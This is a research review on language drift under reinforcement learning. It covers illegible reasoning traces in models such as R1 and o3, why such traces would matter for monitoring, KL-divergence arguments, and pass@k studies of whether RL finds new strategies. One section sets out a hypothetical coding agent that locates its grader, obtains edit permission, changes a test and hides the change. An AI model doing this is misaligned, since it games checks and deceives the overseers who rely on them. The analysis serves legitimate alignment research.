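The collapse depended on both the model and the language. Llama and Qwen kept more than 92% of their words in Chinese or Japanese on the GSM8K tests. Qwen stayed in Ukrainian but switched to English in the Thai run, while Llama mostly stayed in Thai. OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, switched to English in all five languages' runs.

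In each collapse, the model moved toward a language it was already good at. Llama's Ukrainian traces were about one-sixth English before RL. After RL, a Ukrainian student might no longer be able to follow them, but they were not in a code only the model could read.

### Illegible traces and readable answers

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found some traces that were illegible in any language. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another open reasoning model, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Traces were less legible for harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, for larger models.

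Jose also cut off each trace once its legibility fell below a threshold and had the models answer from the text before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text contributed to the answers. But the drop does not show this conclusively, because the cut also left the models with unfinished reasoning and could have removed useful steps that came later.

The results for R1 depended on which company was running the model. Jose had accessed it through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different hosting companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different host. The experiment used 100 graduate-level science questions with three responses to each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the traces were.

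| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. With the new host, no trace scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78% of the original host's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of the new host's. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision. A faulty setup at the original host would explain both the random words and the lower accuracy.

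Jose agreed that bad setups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. Another researcher, commenting on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, also had trouble reproducing the illegible R1 traces. Jose still thinks the evidence that models get some use out of illegible text is interesting, and suspects that the results for Qwen models depend less on the host. An illegible trace could also be more useful to a model than no trace, even if a legible one would be more useful still.

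A faulty server can make a model produce random words without any change to its weights, so such output is not language drift. A researcher who finds gibberish in an open model's traces therefore needs to check for this by testing how well the same installation answers ordinary test questions.

### What Sullivan and Koller prove

Sullivan and Koller ask whether training on correct answers is enough to cause drift, without a flawed reward model or a second learner. They define a policy's drift as

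LD(π) = average of D(human ‖ π), over prompts,

where "human" is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. This is the same swapped divergence that mixing human text into RL reduces, so it does not directly measure how strange the policy's own text is.

Their first theorem is that RL on correct answers sets no upper limit on drift. To prove this, they take the trace people would be least likely to write, append the correct answer, and give this combination more and more of the policy's probability. LD then grows without limit while the reward never falls.

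This proves that such a sequence of policies exists, but not that training would produce it. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence as a training run if its reward never falls, even if a real RL algorithm would never reach the bizarre trace.

LD can also be higher for a policy that writes readable English than for one that almost always writes the bizarre trace. A policy that writes the bizarre trace 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise writes exactly as people do, has an LD of about 6.9 nats. Now suppose people use two phrasings equally often. A policy that writes flawless English but uses one of those phrasings only once in a billion times has an LD of about 9.7 nats.

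The second theorem states that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. A model that keeps fitting its examples at least as well as before must still give them reasonable probability. Sullivan and Koller assume that the process that generates the examples could produce any text, however rarely, so the model cannot make human text arbitrarily unlikely. The limit can still be enormous if the examples differ greatly from human writing. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular RL run.

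The third theorem, discussed with the translation game, is that any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest possible reward. But the necessary divergence can be entirely in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever trace they have written. A policy limited to an LD of about 1.1 nats could keep their traces unchanged and still answer correctly 99.9999% of the time.

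Sullivan and Koller reply that this would still be language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, a policy that copied human traces but gave correct answers would write faulty reasoning and then the right answer, so its traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But the policy could also write more of the rare traces in which people reason correctly. That would raise LD because human mistakes would become less likely, even though people could still read every trace.

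The theorem therefore does not show that higher rewards require less legible traces. Sullivan and Koller go beyond it when they conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the most capable models. They have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

### Three small models on GSM8K

Their experiment tests when drift occurs in practice. They propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behavior. If a model can already solve a task, RL only has to make its existing solutions more common, so its language should change little, as *RL's Razor* also suggests. If the model has to learn something new, its wording may change along with its reasoning.

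Sullivan and Koller trained three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K in English. They trained each model with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, using five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs. From each run they kept the version that did best on 128 held-out problems. To rule out an effect of accuracy, they also compared versions of each model with similar scores.

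They measured legibility by having other models guess the answer from part of a trace, an approach based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models then read the partial trace without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

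The last two columns of the table give the difference in legibility between RL and supervised training, measured as the area under a curve over the cutting points. A negative number means that the RL traces were less legible. In the final column, the readers were models of the same type, given the same kind of training with different seeds.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After supervised training | Legibility to chat models | Legibility to other seeds |
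|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The untrained models often answered a question and then invented new ones, so the accuracy before training includes problems where only the first answer was correct. Qwen already gave a correct first or last answer to 61% of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more of the task, and they were the only models whose RL traces were less legible than their supervised ones. Comparing versions with similar accuracy barely changed the results for the chat models (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

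Those results fit the hypothesis, but they come from only three models. Apart from the novelty of the task, Qwen differed from the other two in being slightly larger and by far the most accurate. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would separate these factors. The supervised traces also had an advantage because they imitated written GSM8K solutions, a format the chat models may have seen in their own training.

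Guessing answers is also an indirect test of legibility, because a readable trace scores badly if it restates the question at length and leaves the decisive calculation until the end. Some of the Llama samples look like this. One describes "the shoes for John's 3 children" as two pairs of shoes for each of his three children before multiplying. Other samples do show a change of meaning. In a problem about the price of grooming a dog, the RL-trained Llama calls the price "the total cost of the dog". Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of these samples is as illegible as some traces from frontier models.

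The paper concludes from the last column that each RL run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. If two runs had developed the same odd habits, the resulting models should have read each other's traces more easily. Separate drift would matter for monitoring, because a second model trained on the same tasks might not understand the first one's traces. But in this comparison RL-trained models read RL traces and supervised models read supervised ones, so a difference in how well the two groups read could also affect the result.

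The content of the traces contributed to the answers. Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one of similar length from another problem and measured how much the probability of the original answer dropped. For the RL-trained models, the average drop ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across models and seeds. This test does not separate the effect of the calculations from that of the odd wording around them.

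### Useful, compressed or left over

In published reasoning traces, o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, wrote strange phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers disagree about whether such wording helps a model reason, saves space, or serves no purpose and persists because training does not remove it.

Pressure to save space could explain the drift in language, because developers often penalize long traces. The forum post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* examines this explanation using DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces became terser as they went on, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

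These abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One abbreviated passage used 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in full words. The post argues that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes. It also cites a trace in which a Chinese phrase contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, so the model probably learned it from human text.

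The post's evidence suggests that this shorthand is neither efficient nor a new language. The evidence is less informative about o3, whose repeated words do not resemble human notes. Repeating "disclaim" is unlikely to save tokens or add meaning. A commenter on the post attributes the repeated words to language drift, in which o3's writing slowly changed because nothing rewarded it for staying humanlike.

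According to figures that commenters cite from a study of o3's traces, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, and odd words like it were more frequent on science questions than in tests for deceptive behavior. Similar wording appears in later models. A GPT-5 trace published by the evaluator METR, part of which Sullivan and Koller reproduce, includes the line "Ear illusions."

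Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study of o3's traces, writes in the discussion that traces from before o3's safety training contained far fewer repeated strings. The supervised part of safety training seems to have caused most of the repetition, but some words had already taken on new meanings during the earlier RL. The repetition and the new meanings may therefore have different causes, and words with new meanings could be useful even if repeating them many times is not.

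Researchers could test whether odd wording helps a model reach correct answers by replacing an odd phrase in the middle of a trace with a plain paraphrase and letting the model continue. If accuracy stayed the same, the exact words would not matter. Deleting the phrase or cutting off the trace is a weaker test, because it also removes any ordinary meaning the phrase had.

Commenters also disagree about why some developers' models write more readable traces than others. nostalgebraist points out that many models from other companies are more capable than o3 and much easier to read, so strong reasoning does not require o3's style. One explanation is that a model that starts RL with clear traces tends to keep them. Schoen suspects instead that developers of readable models have trained on the traces themselves, deliberately or by accident.

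Claude fits both explanations. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said it directly rewarded or penalized reasoning traces in earlier Claude models but stopped with Claude 4.5. The later models still went through supervised training on their predecessors' traces before RL. Anthropic also accidentally showed traces to the grader in some training episodes. Claude's legibility therefore cannot show how traces develop when only the answer affects the reward.

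The evidence from CWM is somewhat clearer because Meta describes both the starting point and the reward. The model learned from supervised reasoning traces before RL, but gibberish still increased later in training until the engineers filtered it out. Meta does not report how common the gibberish became.

Legibility does not always improve from one model to the next. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the evaluator Apollo found that about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

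Odd wording also appears in the text that users see. Sullivan and Koller describe online tools that translate "Claudish", the style of recent Claude models, into plain English. In their example, Claude writes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and the translation is "Only owners can merge."

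## Does drift show that training escapes its starting point?

The drift cases show that RL can make a policy routinely write text that its starting model would almost never produce. They are weaker evidence that RL can find an equally improbable strategy that works.

### The argument from drift

The argument has three steps:

1. The starting model almost never writes degenerate text.
2. After RL, the policy writes it most of the time.
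3. RL is therefore not limited to behavior that a feasible number of samples from the starting model would contain.

The strongest figure is for the summarizer that ended its summaries with pleas such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues report its KL divergence from the supervised model as 250, presumably in nats, since their formula for best-of-n sampling also gives KL in nats.

That formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, shows how hard it would be to get as far by selection alone. For large n the fraction is almost 1, so a divergence of 250 nats requires log n to be about 251:

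n ≈ e^251 ≈ 10^109 samples.

Nobody could draw that many samples. If the figure were in bits instead, it would equal 173 nats, and selection would still need more than 10^75 samples.

Stiennon and colleagues' main runs used one million rollouts. Keeping the best of a million samples gives a divergence of only 12.8 nats. RL can diverge much further with the same number of samples because its changes accumulate from batch to batch. A million rollouts make about 1,950 batches of 512. If this run was as long as the main ones, the log ratio had to grow by an average of only 0.13 nats per batch, which is like making a text 14% more likely each time.

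### Why raw probability is the wrong measure

Any long text is improbable, even ordinary text. If the supervised model's choice of each token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, a typical summary of 48 tokens, the limit in this task, has a probability of about 10^−48. A policy that wrote the same kind of summary with the same variety would give it about the same probability, so the log ratio would be close to zero. Length alone therefore does not make the KL divergence large.

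However, the divergence does rise when a policy loses variety. A policy that wrote one fixed, ordinary summary for each post would give that summary a probability of 1. Its divergence would be 48 × log 10, or about 110 nats, although a reader would find nothing strange in the text. The degenerate summaries all follow much the same template, so lost variety probably accounts for part of the 250 nats.

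Under the same assumption, lost variety can account for at most 110 nats, which is the loss when a policy always writes the same summary for a given post. At least 140 nats must then come from wording that is less likely under the supervised model than its usual summaries. The samples fit this estimate, since misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise" recur across summaries.

The guessing game of Lazaridou and colleagues provides a measure that does not depend on how varied the messages are. A separate language model assigned the unanchored speaker's messages an average log-probability 433 nats lower than that of the original captions. Some of that gap may reflect longer messages.

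The argument therefore holds for text. RL may make a certain kind of text typical even if no one could ever find it by sampling from the starting model.

### From strange text to extreme strategies

An extreme strategy here is a plan that earns a high reward in a way the developers never considered. Suppose a coding agent could get full marks by altering the program that grades it. This takes four unusual actions: finding the grader, getting permission to edit it, changing a test, and covering up the change. The starting model takes each action with probability one in 1,000, and the agent gains nothing until it completes all four.

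The starting model would then complete the plan once in a trillion attempts. The chance of even one success in a million rollouts is about one in a million, so RL would almost certainly have no success to reinforce. Yet a policy that always carried out the plan would be 4 × log 1,000, or about 28 nats, from the starting model. RL could move a summarizer 250 nats and still miss this plan, because KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the starting model, not whether training can reach it.

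RL could reach the degenerate summaries in small steps. The reward model scored only finished summaries, but one extra plea could raise a summary's score slightly. Similarly, if each of the coding agent's four actions raised the reward on its own, RL could reinforce them one at a time, because each would appear about 1,000 times in a million rollouts.

Many real tasks fall between these extremes. An agent might learn to change file permissions on one training task and to inspect test programs on another, which would make the whole plan much less rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can teach a model to do things its starting model cannot. Theory partly supports both sides. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a result that, in many cases, RL succeeds only if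 the starting model is already reasonably likely to produce the desired behavior. It also cites a result that, in some settings, learning from final answers alone is not drastically harder than learning with feedback on every step.

Another difference is that a policy can exploit a flawed scorer without any competence, using whatever meaningless text the scorer overrates, while an effective strategy has to produce a result that passes the check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretrained model as a double-edged sword. It makes useful rollouts common enough for RL to work at all, but a rollout that departs from its habits is likely to be invalid or nonsensical and to earn a poor reward. A scorer that overrates nonsense removes this barrier, so the summarizer's drift is poor evidence about training with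 a reliable check.

The translation and guessing games are better evidence that strange text can be useful, because the agents succeeded at the task using drifted codes that no person would have written. But these codes were easy to reach because both agents were learning, and most of the improvement in German required no drift. The games show that RL can build a working code in small steps, but not that it can find a complex plan whose parts bring no reward on their own.

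### Evidence that RL stays close

*RL's Razor* provides the main evidence that RL tends to stay near its starting model even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with either RL or supervised fine-tuning. The RL reward depended only on whether the model succeeded at the task.

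They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. The RL models learned the new task while losing almost none of their earlier abilities. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task had forgotten much more, especially after training on math.

A smaller experiment linked this forgetting to KL divergence. A simple network was trained to label pictures of digits, and any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so the network could learn many different sets of correct labels. Its divergence from the starting model on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about classifying clothes. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

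The researchers also compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used outside answers. Learning from wrong answers as well made little difference. The digit network retained more of its earlier ability after supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence than after RL, so RL itself was not essential to retaining it.

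A theorem in the paper explains the pattern for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, RL converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. Unless the network's limits prevent it, this policy keeps the successful texts in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of success. Even the closest successful policy can therefore be far away when success is rare, since the divergence is 2.3 nats if the starting model succeeds one time in ten but 13.8 nats if it succeeds one time in a million.

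The theorem also allows for degenerate text. When a reward model scores one strange text above all others, always producing that text is the only optimum, so there is no optimum closer to the starting model, however unlikely the text was before training.

To test whether RL adds new solutions, Yue and colleagues give models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL had taught the trained model solutions that the starting model could not produce, the trained model should stay ahead even when both have hundreds of attempts.

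The researchers compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on math, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. The table shows the model's results on held-out competition-level math problems.

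| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made success on the first attempt far more common, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank. The same pattern appeared on AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems, where another Qwen model solved 23 problems at least once before RL and 19 after, all among the original 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, of which its starting model had already solved 19.

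Lucky guesses explain little of the starting models' success. The researchers read every response that reached a correct answer on the hardest grade-school problems a starting model solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one response contained valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues also measured the starting model's perplexity on the trained model's responses. It was about as low as on the starting model's own most predictable responses, so the trained model's text was not unusual for the starting model. But this test covered only two problems, and perplexity can stay low even when a response includes a rare but decisive choice. One token with a probability of one in 1,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by less than 1%.

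A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is only about 5.5 nats from being routine, so most of the solutions RL strengthened in these experiments were close to the starting model, compared with the summarizer's 250 nats. The networks could have learned more, since a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts.

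More recent work has found similar results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL on verifiable rewards changes a model's outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

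Wu and colleagues found that some models became less certain about each token on average after RL, even as their final answers became more concentrated. A policy may drift in how it writes even if it can solve mostly the same problems as its starting model.

### Evidence that RL goes further

A model can learn to solve some problems during RL while losing the ability to solve others, so a lower score after 256 attempts does not prove that RL taught it nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this argument in reply to Yue and colleagues. It tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during RL, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

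Some of the apparent gains could be chance. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second set of 256 attempts would then have a 23% chance of including a success, even without training. In a further experiment that avoids this difficulty, the researchers applied RL updates only to problems with no success in eight attempts. The trained model solved more problems on hard benchmarks than its starting model did when each had 256 attempts per problem. The choice of training problems seems to affect whether RL extends the range of problems a model can solve.

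Longer training may also matter. NVIDIA describes ProRL, its method for long RL runs, as evidence that more training steps can expand what language models can solve. The company's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in five areas for roughly 16,000 GPU hours.

The training used a KL penalty with a very small weight, β = 0.0001. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty could dominate training and shrink the updates. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, especially when test scores fell or stopped improving. After each reset, the penalty measured distance from that copy, so the total distance from the original model had no fixed limit.

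Average scores rose by 14.7% in math, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher averages do not by themselves show that the trained model found solutions its starting model could never produce. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic because it kept putting its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On harder kinds of puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the report attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

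Long training also produced a mild case of degenerate text. In the third of eight consecutive runs, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and did not stop. This happened even though the reward checked whether answers were correct and the training included a KL penalty. The researchers then penalized responses that failed to end properly.

Several contributors to the NVIDIA report also worked on Wu and colleagues' study, in which more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. Both results can be right, because a model may learn some new solutions and forget others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable on tasks where the starting model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior on tasks at the edge of its ability.

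People can also disagree about what counts as new behavior. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one group of researchers who think RL amplifies old skills and another who think it can combine them into new ones. A model might be able to perform every step of a solution but almost never put the steps together. If RL made it do so routinely, the overall strategy would be new even though the individual steps were not.

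### Whether anchors settle the matter

One objection to the argument from drift is that anchors are easy to add. A KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of the starting model, and with a suitable weight it prevents most gibberish. On this view, unanchored runs reveal little about how developers train models in practice.

But many developers no longer use that penalty, partly because it can limit learning. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.001 left first-attempt success about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

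*Scaling Up RL* disagrees about small penalties, reporting that a penalty ten times weaker kept training stable and preserved variety in the model's choices. It suggests that dropping the penalty makes more sense when RL starts from a pretrained model than when the starting model already writes coherent reasoning. Even so, the reference had to be moved repeatedly to let the policy improve. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorem that a fixed limit on drift also limits the highest possible reward.

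A KL penalty also penalizes gibberish more heavily than an extreme strategy. With β = 0.05, the weight in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, a divergence of 250 nats lowers the reward by 12.5 points. The coding agent's four-step plan, at 28 nats, lowers it by 1.4. The main obstacle to learning the plan is that the model would rarely sample it during training.

### Small models and weak rewards

The most dramatic cases of drift involved small networks, crude scorers or both. The summarizer that wrote "pls halp" was trained against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the agents in the games had learned little English beyond their task. Better starting models and more reliable rewards seem to reduce the damage, and recent models usually write readable text even after extensive RL.

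The problem has not disappeared with scale, however. Meta's engineers had to filter gibberish out of CWM's training, and a 72-billion-parameter judge rewarded a policy that wrote only brief introductory phrases. These cases are less extreme than the summarizer, but they show that a stronger model or scorer does not rule out degenerate output.

Small models also limit the evidence on the other side. *RL's Razor* tested language models of 3 billion parameters and leaves open whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds at the largest scales. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and leave open whether more RL could eventually surpass the starting model. Increasing the number of attempts per training prompt from 8 to 32 slightly widened the range of problems their model could solve. They suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts over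 many turns and gets feedback from its surroundings, might take RL further.

A more capable starting model can also reduce how far RL has to move the policy. A weak model might complete the coding agent's plan once in a trillion attempts, while a stronger one that understands the grading program might do so once in 1,000. A million rollouts would then include about a thousand successes, and making the plan routine would take only 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. The trained policy could therefore adopt an extreme strategy that its starting model already uses occasionally.
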